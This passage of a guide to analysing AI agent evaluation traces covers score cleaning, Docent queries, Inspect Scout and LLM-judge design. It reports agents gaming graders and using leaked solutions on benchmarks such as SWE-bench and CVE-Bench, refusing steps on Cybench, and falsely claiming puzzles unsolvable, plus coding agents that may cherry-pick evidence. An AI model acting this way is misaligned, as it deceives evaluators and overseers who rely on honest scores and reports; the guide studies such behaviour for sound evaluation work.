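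In 2025, CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for both, using the method described in its *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three language models each received the trace, the original score, the intended solution and a rubric with examples of what to flag and what to ignore. Each model rated its confidence in each suspected case from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported only cases averaging at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating had apparently led to a pass. The shares below are lower bounds because the review may have missed some cases.

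| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Share of logs with a pass due to cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, CAISI's own version (known software flaws) | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Most of these rates are very low, but they are averages over several models. In CAISI's counts, all five cases of grader gaming on SWE-bench Verified came from one model, o4-mini, which attempted 498 tasks once each. Its rate was therefore 1%, and the other four models' rate was zero. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, so the false passes were concentrated in those tasks. Either pattern could distort a comparison far more than the average suggests.

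The models in CAISI's logs are now old, and newer evidence suggests that the problem has grown. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model in its analysis attempted to cheat in some cybersecurity runs, though most of these attempts may have achieved nothing. Cursor, which sells a coding tool, reran SWE-bench Pro with the known leaks closed. The difference from the standard score was under 1 point for Opus 4.6, 14.1 points for Opus 4.8 at its "Max" setting and 20.7 points for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5. The stricter set-up also blocks some legitimate uses of tools, so not all of the difference is due to cheating.

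Answers can also leak through training, and then the trace may show no search. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its auditors considered almost impossible. One, from Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the instructions didn't call for. The model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Without that reasoning, the solution would look to a judge like an unusually good guess.

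### Lucky passes

Some agents pass after a run that few people would want to imitate. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,614 traces from eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. For each of the 47 tasks with enough passing runs, it merged several of those runs into a branching map of the steps that had led to success, then scored other runs against the map. A run scored well if it covered the steps on the map and moved from reading to editing to testing without much backtracking.

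Of 1,136 passing runs, 122 (10.7%) scored below the cut-off, and Sahoo and colleagues call these Lucky Passes. The share ranged from 0.5% of passes for Opus 4.5 to 23.2% for GPT-4.1.

"Lucky" here means that the agent's process looked weak. Nobody reran those agents to see whether they would pass again. The cut-off is also somewhat arbitrary. Sahoo and colleagues chose it because it best separated passes from failures on one scoring formula, then applied it to another. Of the 122 runs, 42 reached a fix by repeated trial and error, and 15 found a valid but unusual solution. Only 41 fall under incomplete fixes that the tests failed to catch. Those would be real grader errors, and they make up 3.6% of all passes.

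Dropping every Lucky Pass before comparing runs would be a mistake, because keeping only the passes that look orderly will itself make orderly work appear to go with success. Repeating the runs is a better way to tell whether a pass was due to luck.

### What to exclude or re-mark, and in what order

The following order puts faults that affect a whole task before those that affect single runs:

1. Run each task's reference solution through its grader. Read failed runs on tasks that nearly every agent fails, or on which one scaffold scores far below another. Repair or drop a faulty task for all agents at once.
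2. Set aside runs that crashed before the agent finished, and run them again. Keep timeouts, but analyse them separately.
3. Where only the grader was wrong, re-mark every run of the task, including the passes.
4. Search the passed runs for leaked answers and grader gaming, and confirm the hits by hand. Don't use a confirmed case as the successful half of a pair.
5. Leave untidy but genuine passes in the data.

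Terminal-Bench's version numbers follow a similar logic. According to the version 4.0 announcement, everyone must rerun the agents after a change to the instructions, environment or resource limits, but only needs to mark the old runs again after a change to the tests.

Rerunning the affected runs is better than excluding them, because exclusion can favour the model that triggers more faults. Suppose two models would each pass 60 of 100 runs on a machine with enough memory. The first model uses more memory and crashes in 20 runs, 18 of which it would have failed anyway. Without the crashed runs, it passes 58 of 80, or 72.5%, and looks clearly better than the second model, which passes 60%. If the crashes count as failures, it scores 58%. Excluding the crashed runs also removes 18 of the first model's 40 failures, probably the ones on its most demanding tasks, so any list of its failure patterns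 will be incomplete.

Cheating is harder to handle because the agent may cheat again on a rerun. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests discarding runs with cheating when they are rare and marking them as failures when they are common.

The choice of how to mark cheating runs greatly changed METR's (2026) results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same scaffold. METR estimated the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, which is METR's usual rule, and over 270 hours when it counted as success. Discarding the cheating runs gave 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then had no data left. METR did not consider any of the three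 figures a robust measurement.

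## How do queries select runs, feed the judge and count its answers?

Once the marks are as reliable as possible, the researcher has to find tasks worth comparing, bring together their failed and passed runs, give them to a judge and count its answers. Doing this by hand makes it easy to pick examples that suit a theory. Software can divide the work into query steps and reading steps. A query step uses a database query to select, join or count runs without a language model. A reading step runs a batch of judge calls on the rows that a query returned.

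### Runs as tables

Docent keeps runs in collections, and each collection works like a small database. Transluce's *DQL Schema* lists four tables:

| Table | Each row is | Main columns |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_runs` | One run | `id`, `metadata_json` |
| `transcripts` | One agent's messages in a run | `agent_run_id`, `messages` |
| `transcript_groups` | A set of transcripts within a run | `agent_run_id`, `name` |
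| `judge_results` | One judge's answer about a run | `agent_run_id`, `rubric_id`, `rubric_version`, `output` |

Most runs have one transcript, but a run in which two agents debate would have two. The `agent_run_id` column links each transcript and judge answer to its run.

The `metadata_json` column holds whatever the researcher uploaded about the run, such as the task, model, scaffold, score and error code. A query can control only for variables recorded there. If the metadata omits reasoning effort, for instance, the query will group low-effort and high-effort runs together, even though they behave like runs of different agents.

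Docent Query Language (DQL) is a subset of SQL, the standard language for querying databases. According to Transluce, a DQL query is a single statement that can read data but not change it, and it returns at most 10,000 rows. It must name each column to return, because DQL rejects `*`, which selects all columns in ordinary SQL. Each query also covers only one collection, so it can't compare two models until someone uploads their runs to the same collection. Transluce expects coding agents to write most DQL, but a person who wants to check the results still has to be able to read the queries.

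### A query that finds regression tasks

The query below finds regression tasks, which are tasks on which a model scores lower than the model it is compared with, often its predecessor. It assumes that the metadata fields are named `task`, `model` and `score`, and that a score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.

```sql
WITH task_scores AS (
  SELECT metadata_json->>'task' AS task,
         metadata_json->>'model' AS model,
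         AVG(CAST(metadata_json->>'score' AS DOUBLE PRECISION)) AS avg_score,
         COUNT(id) AS runs
  FROM agent_runs
  GROUP BY metadata_json->>'task', metadata_json->>'model'
)
SELECT older.task,
       older.avg_score AS older_score,
       newer.avg_score AS newer_score,
       newer.runs
FROM task_scores older
JOIN task_scores newer ON newer.task = older.task
WHERE older.model = 'model-1'
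  AND newer.model = 'model-2'
  AND newer.avg_score < older.avg_score
ORDER BY newer.avg_score - older.avg_score
```

| Lines | What they do |
|---|---|
| 1 and 8 | Create a temporary table named `task_scores` |
| 2–3 | Take the task and the model from the metadata |
| 4 | Turn the score from text into a number and average it |
| 5 | Count the runs behind each average |
| 6–7 | Use every run in the collection, and average together those with the same task and model |
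| 9–12 | Choose the columns of the final result |
| 13–14 | Use `task_scores` twice, under the names `older` and `newer`, and put rows about the same task side by side |
| 15–16 | Keep only rows with the older model on the left and the newer one on the right |
| 17 | Keep only tasks on which the newer model scored lower |
| 18 | List the largest drops first |

Suppose each model attempted the log-counting task five times. The older model passed four times and the newer one passed twice. `task_scores` then has two rows for this task, with averages of 0.8 and 0.4. The join puts these rows side by side, and the task stays in the result because the newer model's average is lower.

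Some tasks on the list will be there by chance. If an older and a newer model each pass a task 80% of the time and attempt it five times, the newer one will score lower in 34% of comparisons. Requiring a gap of at least two passes cuts that to 11%. Without such a threshold, much of the judge's output will explain regressions that don't exist.

### Failed and passed runs side by side

The next query returns the runs themselves. Each row pairs one failed run by the newer model with one passed run of the same task by the older model.

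```sql
WITH runs AS (
  SELECT id,
         metadata_json->>'task' AS task,
         metadata_json->>'model' AS model,
         CAST(metadata_json->>'score' AS DOUBLE PRECISION) AS score
  FROM agent_runs
),
regressions AS (
  SELECT task
  FROM runs
  GROUP BY task
  HAVING AVG(CASE WHEN model = 'model-2' THEN score END)
       < AVG(CASE WHEN model = 'model-1' THEN score END)
)
SELECT r.task,
       failed.id AS failed_run,
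       passed.id AS passed_run
FROM regressions r
JOIN runs failed ON failed.task = r.task
  AND failed.model = 'model-2' AND failed.score = 0
JOIN runs passed ON passed.task = r.task
  AND passed.model = 'model-1' AND passed.score = 1
ORDER BY r.task, failed.id, passed.id
```

The first block turns the metadata into ordinary columns. The second is a shorter version of the earlier search for regression tasks, and compares the newer model's average with the older model's on each task. For each regression task, the last block pairs every failed run by `model-2` with every passed run by `model-1`. The log-counting task has three failed runs and four passed runs, so it produces 12 rows.

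Changing `model-1` to `model-2` in the last join pairs the newer model's failures with its own successes. The query then returns six rows for the same task, and differences between the two models no longer affect the comparison. However, it omits any task the newer model never passed, and those tasks may be the worst regressions.

A task with 25 failed and 25 passed runs yields 625 pairs, so 16 such tasks reach the 10,000-row limit. According to Transluce's *Execute DQL Queries*, a cut-off result carries a marker named `truncated`, and the researcher can fetch the remaining rows in pages. Because the query sorts by task name, anyone who overlooks the marker will lose whole tasks from the end of the alphabet.

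### From rows to judge calls

Docent connects queries to judges through analysis plans, which Transluce released in June 2026. An analysis plan is a Python script of query steps and reading steps. A step can use the results of earlier steps, so the steps form a graph, and Docent determines the order in which to run them.

Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains that each row of a query's result becomes one judge call. The prompt contains placeholders named after the columns, and Docent fills them with the row's values. If the script declares that a column holds run IDs, Docent inserts the full text of each run in place of its ID.

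The shape of the query therefore decides how many calls the judge gets and how much it reads in each. The SQL function `ARRAY_AGG` collapses many rows into a list in one row. Applied to the log-counting task, it offers three arrangements:

| Each row holds | Judge calls | Traces per call | Traces read in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failed run and one passed run | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| One failed run and a list of passed runs | 3 | 5 | 15 |
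| A list of failed runs and a list of passed runs | 1 | 7 | 7 |

Longer lists reduce the total number of tokens the judge reads but make each prompt longer. If every trace has 200,000 tokens, the prompt for the single call in the last row contains 1.4 million. The answers from the 12 pairs aren't independent, because each failed run appears in four of them. A fault that the judge reports in eight of the 12 comparisons may therefore come from just two runs.

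Collapsing also lets one judge call summarise the answers from many others. In an example from Transluce's documentation, a query picks 100 traces, and a small model describes the mistakes in each one in a sentence or two. A second query collapses the 100 descriptions into a single row, and a larger model sorts the mistakes into five to ten categories. This takes 101 calls, none of which reads more than one trace.

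Transluce advises comparing traces directly only to propose hypotheses, because a model asked how two traces differ is likely to produce a difference whether or not it is valid. To measure something, such as how long agents explore files before they edit, Transluce recommends having the judge assess each trace separately and comparing the results afterwards. An investigation therefore starts with queries that return two runs per row and switches to one run per row once there is something to count.

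### Review before running

Transluce designed analysis plans in response to the faults of coding agents. Claude Code or Codex can analyse a set of traces and write a fluent report, but Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that such agents may parse data wrongly, make unjustified assumptions, or cherry-pick examples to support a misleading story. These errors aren't visible in the finished report, and the decisions behind it are hard to find in hundreds of lines of logs.

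In an analysis plan, the coding agent still writes the script, but calling a step only registers it. Docent shows the plan on a web page with each query, each prompt and the expected answer format. Query steps run without approval, since they are fast and change nothing. Reading steps can wait until a person approves them. After they run, the page shows one result per row, and a researcher can open the trace it came from.

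However, approval is optional, since a user can set Docent to approve reading steps automatically and a script can do the same for a single plan. Even a careful reviewer can miss an error in a query that looks reasonable. The plan also doesn't prevent someone from running ten analyses and reporting only the most striking one, though it does leave a record of how each result was produced.

In a demonstration, Transluce looked for cheating in SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent software changes. The query sorted the passed runs by ID and took the first 200, and GPT-5.5 checked each one. Docent's run IDs are random, so sorting by them gives an arbitrary sample that anyone can reproduce. Sorting by date or task could have filled the sample with runs from one model or a few tasks.

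Docent also stores the judge's answers. It identifies each step by its inputs and settings, and when a script runs again, Docent reuses the results of any unchanged steps. A researcher can therefore add a step at the end and run only that step. But getting the same result again from an unchanged script is no evidence that the judge is consistent, because Docent is returning the stored answers.

### Counting the answers

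After a judge labels individual runs, another query can count the labels. For example, the judge might label each of 100 runs "match" or "no match", using a rubric about whether the agent searched the compressed log as plain text.

```sql
SELECT ar.metadata_json->>'score' AS score,
       jr.output->>'label' AS label,
       COUNT(jr.id) AS runs
FROM judge_results jr
JOIN agent_runs ar ON ar.id = jr.agent_run_id
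WHERE jr.rubric_id = 'plain-search' AND jr.rubric_version = 2
GROUP BY ar.metadata_json->>'score', jr.output->>'label'
```

The join attaches each answer to its run's score, and the last line counts the runs for every combination of the two:

| Score | Label | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | match | 38 |
| 1 | match | 2 |
| 0 | no match | 9 |
| 1 | no match | 51 |

These are the same lopsided counts as in the earlier example. A smaller difference would need a statistical test to check whether it could be due to chance. The condition on `rubric_version` is easy to forget, but the query needs it because Docent keeps the answers given under earlier versions of a rubric. Without it, the query would count some runs twice, once under wording the researcher has since rejected.

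### Other ways to combine queries and judges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built Inspect Scout with Meridian Labs, and AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes its central part, the scanner. A scanner is a function that takes a trace, or part of one, and returns a result. It can be a prompt for a language model or a word search. The researcher first filters the traces, for example by benchmark and model, and Scout then applies the scanner to each remaining trace.

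The results come back as a table. Its columns, listed in Meridian Labs' *Workflow*, include the task, the model, whether the run succeeded, which limit ended it, and the scanner's answer and explanation. In this standard approach, the judge reads each trace separately, and failed and passed runs are then compared in the table. By default, a scanner that reports several findings for a trace produces several rows for it, so the table can have more rows than there are runs.

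Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, demonstrate the pipeline on the Cybench hacking puzzles, where a model had done unexpectedly badly. They found that some agents had refused to carry out key steps. The researchers first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", which turned up a few cases but missed refusals worded differently. They then switched to a language model that sorted each run into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

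Dubois and colleagues also compared the scanner's answers with human labels. They found agents that had quietly given up, claiming that the puzzle was unsolvable, and widened their definition of an indirect refusal to include these cases. Their pipeline makes this check a separate step before anyone uses the results. Docent can also store human labels, but an analysis plan will run without them.

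METR's *Running Scout Scans* documents a system named Hawk, in which one SQL query picks run IDs from a database of results, Scout's scanners read those runs, and another SQL query counts the answers. Hawk does not start if any selected run is unavailable, and it stops with an error rather than scan fewer runs than the researcher chose. This is safer than relying on the researcher to notice a row limit.

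*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Scale AI that also automates the choice of questions. One group of language-model agents reads a sample of traces and proposes hypotheses. A second group tests each hypothesis on the whole collection by extracting the relevant feature from every trace and comparing it between sets of traces, such as successes and failures.

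### What a query can answer without a judge

The developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Terminal Bench 2.0*, loaded 10,947 runs by 27 agents on 89 tasks into SQLite, a small database program, and used no judge. His data came from the benchmark's result files, which record scores, errors and times but not what the agents wrote. Timeouts accounted for 92.9% of the 1,718 errors. On one task, compiling the game Doom for a different type of processor, all 123 runs failed and 109 of them timed out.

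Willison also joined two agents' scores by task, much as the regression query does, and kept the tasks on which their averages differed by more than 0.3. Claude Opus 4.6, in a scaffold called Judy, did better on six of these, and GPT-5.3-Codex, in one called Droid, did better on 13. Willison concludes that the differences are more than noise. He is surely right about the two tasks where one agent passed every run and the other passed none. The seven tasks with a gap of 0.4 are less clear, because two agents that each pass 80% of the time would differ by at least that much in 22% of comparisons over five runs each.

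Even these simple counts depend on choices that are easy to miss:

- **Missing scores.** In Willison's ranking, the scaffold Crux with Claude Opus 4.6 scores 67.0%, just above the scaffold Mux with the same model at 66.5%. Yet Crux passed 272 of its 445 runs and Mux 296. SQL's `AVG` skips missing values, and 39 of the Crux runs apparently had no score. With those counted as failures, Crux falls to 61.1%. The regression query above would make the same mistake.
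- **Inconsistent names.** GPT-5.3-Codex appears under two names, with and without the prefix `openai/`, so a query that groups runs by model treats it as two models. The Crux entry even carries the name of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.
- **Definitions.** The scaffold Simple-Codex has 67 errors in one table and 92 in another. The first table leaves out runs that passed despite an error.
- **Pooled tasks.** Passed runs took 423 seconds on average and failed ones 541, from which Willison infers that failing agents spend longer trying. These averages mix easy and hard tasks, so they have the same flaw as the early comparisons of run length.

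A query is enough when the answer is already a field in the data, or when simple rules can extract it. This covers timeouts, error codes, run times, token counts, numbers of steps and standard messages such as "command not found". Using a judge for these would add cost and possible mistakes. When GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, the most useful clue was the timeout rate. A summary by Transluce on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page reports that the newer model timed out in 49% of runs and the older one in 29%. Somebody still has to read the traces to find out what the newer model was doing when time ran out, and whether that work was sensible.

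Answering questions about meaning, such as whether an agent misunderstood the instructions, ignored a warning or gave up, also requires reading the run. A text search can partly answer some other questions. For example, a search for `zgrep` would find most of the agents that searched the compressed log correctly, but it would miss an agent that unpacked the file first and wrongly include one that considered `zgrep` and then didn't use it.

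### Correct queries, wrong labels

A correct query can still give a wrong answer if the marks or labels in the database are wrong. Willison's data came from Terminal-Bench 2.0, before Buchanan and colleagues repaired its faulty tasks. One of the six tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did better was overfull-hbox, whose old grader had passed bad work. The query returned the recorded scores correctly, but the grader may account for part of the difference.

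Judges' labels carry the same risk, and the effect depends on which runs the judge mislabels. Suppose 50 runs failed and 50 passed, and the agent made a certain mistake in 40 of the failed runs and 10 of the passed ones. A judge that mislabels about one run in five, among both failed and passed runs, will report the mistake in 34 failed runs and 16 passed ones. The gap shrinks from 60 percentage points to 36, but the mistake still appears more common in failed runs.

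Errors that depend on the outcome are worse. Suppose instead that the mistake occurred in 20 runs of each group, so it had no connection with failure. A judge that can tell which runs failed may be more likely to report mistakes in them. If it finds all 20 real cases in the failed runs and adds 15 false ones, but finds only 15 of the 20 in the passed runs, the query will show the mistake in 70% of failed runs and 30% of passed runs. Running the query again, or adding more runs labelled by the same judge, would only make the false result look more certain. To discover the error, someone has to check a sample of labels from both passed and failed runs against the traces.

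## What does the judge see, and what is it asked?

Each label or explanation in the database comes from a call to an LLM judge. The researcher decides how much of the trace to include, whether to reveal that the run failed, and how to word the question, and each of these choices can change the answer.

### The parts of a judge call

Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges* describes a prompt template with three required parts. For the invented log-counting task, a researcher could fill them in like this:

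| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Rubric | A definition of the behaviour (searching a compressed file as plain text) and steps for deciding whether it occurred |
| Trace | The task instructions, the agent's commands and the computer's outputs, written out as text |
| Output format | A `label`, either "match" or "no match", and an `explanation` with citations |

If a call produces no usable answer, Docent records the call as failed. The researcher should repeat such calls, because counting them as "no match" would make the behaviour look rarer than it is.

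Fixed labels are easy to count, but they force unclear cases into a category. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding an "other" label with an explanation, which can also reveal unexpected behaviour. CAISI gave the reviewers it used to detect cheating such a label, plus a separate flag for cheating that led directly to a pass. A similar flag would be useful for failed runs, since an agent can make a mistake that doesn't affect the result.

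The judge reads a text version of the run, which may be incomplete. According to Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, Inspect Scout numbers the messages and keeps the agent's reasoning and tool outputs, but removes system messages by default. These often hold the agent's standing instructions, so a judge asked whether the agent broke its instructions may not see them. Docent doesn't support images, so its judges can't check whether an agent misread a chart.

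Docent also hides metadata, such as the model and the score, unless the researcher reveals particular fields. Transluce notes that transcript names remain visible by default, so a name like "failed-attempt-3" would give away the outcome.

### What a citation proves

Both tools can make the judge cite the messages that support its explanation, and they turn these citations into links. A person can then check a claim about a very long trace in a minute or two.

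A working citation proves that the passage exists, but not that the judge understood it or that it mattered. In the failed log-counting run, a judge could cite the last step, where the agent stops without checking its total, and blame the failure on that. But the agent that passed didn't check its total either.

Citations are also weak support for claims about what an agent never did. If a judge writes that the agent never unpacked the file, no single passage can confirm it, so the reader has to search the whole trace.

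In an analysis with several steps, the links may not lead straight to the traces. Transluce points out that a step can cite only the items passed directly into it. For example, if one judge summarises the traces and another sorts the summaries into categories, the second judge can cite only the summaries.

### Three kinds of request

A researcher can ask a judge to mark one behaviour in one run, to explain one failed run, or to compare a failed run with a passed run of the same task.

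The narrowest request is to mark one behaviour. The judge can answer the same question about passed and failed runs, so its answers can be counted. But it will only find behaviour the researcher has already thought of.

An open request for an explanation can reveal something new, but it is usually worded as if the agent made a mistake. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt of this kind, used in a system that turns traces of past runs into written advice for an agent's later runs. For a failed run, the prompt states that the run failed and asks the model to identify the critical mistake or wasted steps, and what the agent should have done instead. It has no option for saying that the agent did nothing wrong, so the model could easily invent a mistake when the real cause was a grader error or an unreasonable time limit.

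When the system has both successful and failed traces, it uses a contrastive prompt. For each pair, the model must "find the EARLIEST decision point where the successful and failed agents diverged". It then has to state:

1. what the failed agent did wrong, with the exact action
2. what the successful agent did instead, with the exact action
3. the general rule that explains the difference.

Naming an exact action from each run makes the answer easy to check. An early difference is also worth looking for, since later ones may only be its consequences. But the earliest difference is often trivial, like the choice between "search" and "check" in the two Django runs described earlier.

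One of Zhu and colleagues' cases shows the problem. Two agents with different written advice tried to buy the same yellow pillow cover from a simulated online shop, and both opened the same product page. One chose the colour and size before opening the Features tab, while the other opened the tab first. Both clicked "Buy Now" from inside the tab, where the button doesn't work. The successful agent went back to the product page and bought the cover, but the failed agent kept clicking and ran out of steps. A judge that followed the prompt literally might report the order of the early clicks, although the agents' reactions to the error look much more important.

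To compare runs within a task, a researcher should also fill the prompt with runs of that one task. Zhu and colleagues use traces from the same type of task, such as heating an object and putting it somewhere, so the successful and failed agents may have faced different rooms. The advice library as a whole raised the agent's success rate on household tasks from 75.4% to 96.3% in its best cycle, but this doesn't show that the model found the right point of divergence in each pair.

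Transluce suggests a slightly different comparison prompt, which asks the judge to compare a failed run with the successful ones, summarise the main failure modes, and then consider whether avoiding them mattered to the successes. This is probably better for diagnosis, because it directs the judge away from differences that didn't affect the outcome. The judge's answer is still only a hypothesis to test by counting.

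The wording of the request can matter even when the judge sees the same trace. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested judges on faults that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw every step scored 1.00 for separating faulty runs from the fault-free originals when it had to check each step, but 0.69 when it had to judge the reply.

### Should the judge know that the run failed?

A judge that knows a run failed can look for the fault straight away, but it may read ordinary steps as mistakes. Scout and Docent let the researcher choose whether to tell the judge the outcome. CAISI showed its reviewers the score, which made sense because they were looking for passes that the agent hadn't earned.

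Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured how far a claim about the outcome can sway a judge. Four judge models read traces from five datasets and could run code or inspect files to check the agent's work. Each judge gave a verdict, then judged the same run again with a note claiming that a domain expert had confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The note overturned up to 40% of the initially correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. Even a hedged remark from someone who had "only skimmed" the run overturned about 10%.

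On four of the five datasets, false notes of failure did more damage than false notes of success. In 67% to 75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion in its own words, and then deferred to the note, so a more thorough reading wouldn't have prevented these errors.

The 40% figure doesn't apply directly to failure analysis, because these notes were false, while an outcome grader's mark is usually correct. The figure is most relevant to runs where a faulty grader rejected a correct solution.

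In another experiment, closer to ordinary failure analysis, Brown and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and mark which errors from a fixed list each one contained. It marked more errors when told in a note that they were present, but being told only to check for them had a much smaller effect. "Check whether the agent misread a command's output" is therefore a safer request than "The agent misread a command's output. Find where."

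Brown and colleagues also tested remedies on the same model, which had given up 18% of its correct verdicts after reading a false note. Requiring it to cite specific evidence for each requirement of the task reduced this only to 16%. A one-line warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable reduced it to 5%, but the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see.

The warning also made the judge less likely to correct its mistakes. When its first verdict was wrong, the note contradicting it was true, and the judge corrected the verdict 30% of the time without the warning but only 12% of the time with it. Telling a judge to distrust the outcome may therefore also lead it to ignore the outcome when it is correct.

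A reasonable compromise is to hide the outcome from the judge when the researcher plans to compare labels between passed and failed runs, and to reveal it when the researcher wants to explain a known failure. When comparing two runs, the judge could list the differences before learning the outcomes. Even if the score is hidden, the judge may be able to infer the outcome from a trace that ends with a failed test or a timeout message.

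### From a vague idea to a rubric

"Why did the agent fail?" is too broad for a judge to answer consistently. Dubois and colleagues recommend narrowing it to a question such as whether missing tools cause failures, and then to a signal such as the message "command not found". Many behaviours have no obvious signal. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann observes that even people struggle to agree on definitions of behaviours like sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

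Judges can also apply a definition in ways its writer didn't intend. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* warns that they read rubrics literally and inconsistently. It describes a tool that turns a rough description into a decision procedure:

1. The researcher describes the behaviour in a sentence, for example that the agent repeatedly calls a missing program.
2. A language model reads a sample of traces, drafts a rubric and asks about unclear cases.
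3. The researcher finds runs on which the judge's label differs from a human's.
4. The model rewrites the rubric to resolve these disagreements, and the researcher tries it again.

Suppose the first rubric for the log-counting task only asks whether the agent mishandled the compressed file. Three disagreements could lead to three changes:

| What the agent did | Judge | Human | New rule |
|---|---|---|---|
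| Unpacked the file, then searched the copy with `grep` | Match | No match | Ignore searches of an unpacked copy |
| Considered `grep` in its reasoning but ran `zgrep` | Match | No match | Count only commands the agent ran |
| Ran `grep`, noticed the zero and used `zgrep` | No match | Match | Count a plain search even if the agent corrected it |

The last rule depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Runs like this one could account for the two passes among the 40 matches in the earlier count. If the rubric excluded corrected searches, almost every match would be a failure by definition, and the count would be little help in judging whether a plain search leads to failure. A rubric should therefore describe the behaviour without mentioning its effect on the result.

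A rewritten rubric will fit the disagreements that prompted the changes, so the researcher needs new labelled runs to find out whether it works in general. Transluce now recommends analysis plans instead of this process as the main way to use Docent. They are quicker, but a researcher who labels no runs by hand may not discover what the judge's instructions leave unclear.

### What to leave out of a long trace

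Some traces are too long for a judge to read at once, and a judge may overlook details even in a trace that fits. The simplest solution is to show the judge only part of the trace. Docent, for example, can select the last five messages or the three messages on either side of the first recorded error. The messages keep their original numbers, so citations still point to the right place in the full trace. For human readers, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading about five turns on each side of an interesting moment, or reading only the start and end of some traces in order to cover more traces.

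A slice of the trace around an error would miss the log-counting failure, because a search with zero matches doesn't produce an error message. When there is an error, its cause may come much earlier.

A judge that sees only a slice of a run can also miss what an action was for. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) had judges rank an agent's actions, first with only the history up to each action and then with more of what followed. When the judges saw the whole run, an action's rank changed by 3.30 places on average. In one household task, a judge gave low scores to the steps that prepared for heating a mug, then raised them after seeing what they led to. But later events can also mislead a judge, since a sensible decision may look foolish once the run has gone wrong.

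In Transluce's 100-trace example, one model summarises each trace and another sorts the summaries. This works only if the first model includes the important details. A summary of the failed run might accurately report that the agent searched three log files and counted 58 errors but omit the suspicious zero, and the second model couldn't recover it from the summary.

Random sampling helps when there are too many traces, but not when individual traces are too long. It can also miss rare problems. If a failure pattern occurs in 2% of runs, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing no example of it. Dubois and colleagues therefore also recommend deliberately looking at unusual runs, such as those close to a step limit or passing runs with suspiciously few steps. This finds more rare behaviour, but the proportions in such a sample don't apply to the whole collection.

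### AgentScope: structure first, judgement later

Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing with Insights*, describe a system called AgentScope that divides the reading of a failed trace into many small questions. It works in three stages:

1. **Build a graph.** Software and a language model convert the trace into a graph of steps. Each step has fields for its purpose, the agent's reasoning and action, and signals such as confidence or the end of the task. Links show which steps depend on which.
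2. **Check for ten types of failure.** These include ignoring instructions, repeating steps, stopping too early and calling a tool incorrectly. Each type has its own rule and its own judge prompt, which contains only the relevant fields. To detect a mismatch between intention and action, for instance, the judge sees the purpose of the previous step and the tool call that followed. It returns true or false, a reason and a subtype.
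3. **Choose the decisive error.** A judge reviews all the suspected failures alongside the full trace and picks the one that best explains the bad result.

Bi and colleagues compared AgentScope with two simpler methods. One gives a judge the whole trace at once, and the other shows it the trace step by step, with only the history so far. They used two datasets. Who&When has 184 failed traces in which people marked the mistaken step. For AgentErrata, Bi and colleagues made 303 traces by inserting failures into successful runs. The table shows how often each method named exactly the marked step, with GPT-5.1 as the judge and no reference solution:

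| Dataset | AgentScope | Whole trace | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata | 31.4% | 3.3% | 1.3% |
| Who&When, automatically generated agents | 25.4% | 21.4% | 25.4% |
| Who&When, hand-built agents | 22.4% | 3.4% | 24.1% |

AgentScope's large lead on AgentErrata is not strong evidence that it would do as well on natural failures, because Bi and colleagues inserted the same ten types of failure that AgentScope checks for. On Who&When, AgentScope led on both parts of the dataset with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, but with GPT-5.1 it did no better than the step-by-step method. All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and a stronger judge might need less help with a long trace.

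Bi and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Who&When partly to its labels, which usually mark the first mistake, whereas AgentScope looks for the most consequential one. In one trace, the label is on step 4, where a web-browsing agent returned a page of search results without extracting the information it needed. The agent could still have recovered, but by steps 11 and 15 it was repeatedly clicking the same page, and a content filter then ended the run. A judge could reasonably name any of these as the point of failure, depending on whether the researcher asked for the first error, the most damaging one or the one that ended the run.

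The extra structure also requires many more judge calls. With GPT-4o, AgentScope needed seven calls and about 25 seconds for a four-step trace, and 242 calls and about 750 seconds for a 120-step trace. Bi and colleagues suggest running the checks in parallel to save time.

AgentScope might catch the error in the log-counting run, because its check for failed tool calls covers empty results. But searches that find nothing are common in successful runs too, and AgentScope examines the failed run without comparing it to a successful one.

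## How accurate are judges about what happened in a run?

A judge can overlook something the agent did, or report something the agent didn't do. To measure both mistakes, researchers have people label a sample of runs and compare the judge's labels with theirs. Suppose people have read 1,000 runs of the log-counting task and found that the agent searched the compressed file as plain text in 50 of them. A judge reads the same runs:

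| | Judge flags the run | Judge doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 runs with the behaviour | 45 | 5 |
| 950 runs without it | 95 | 855 |

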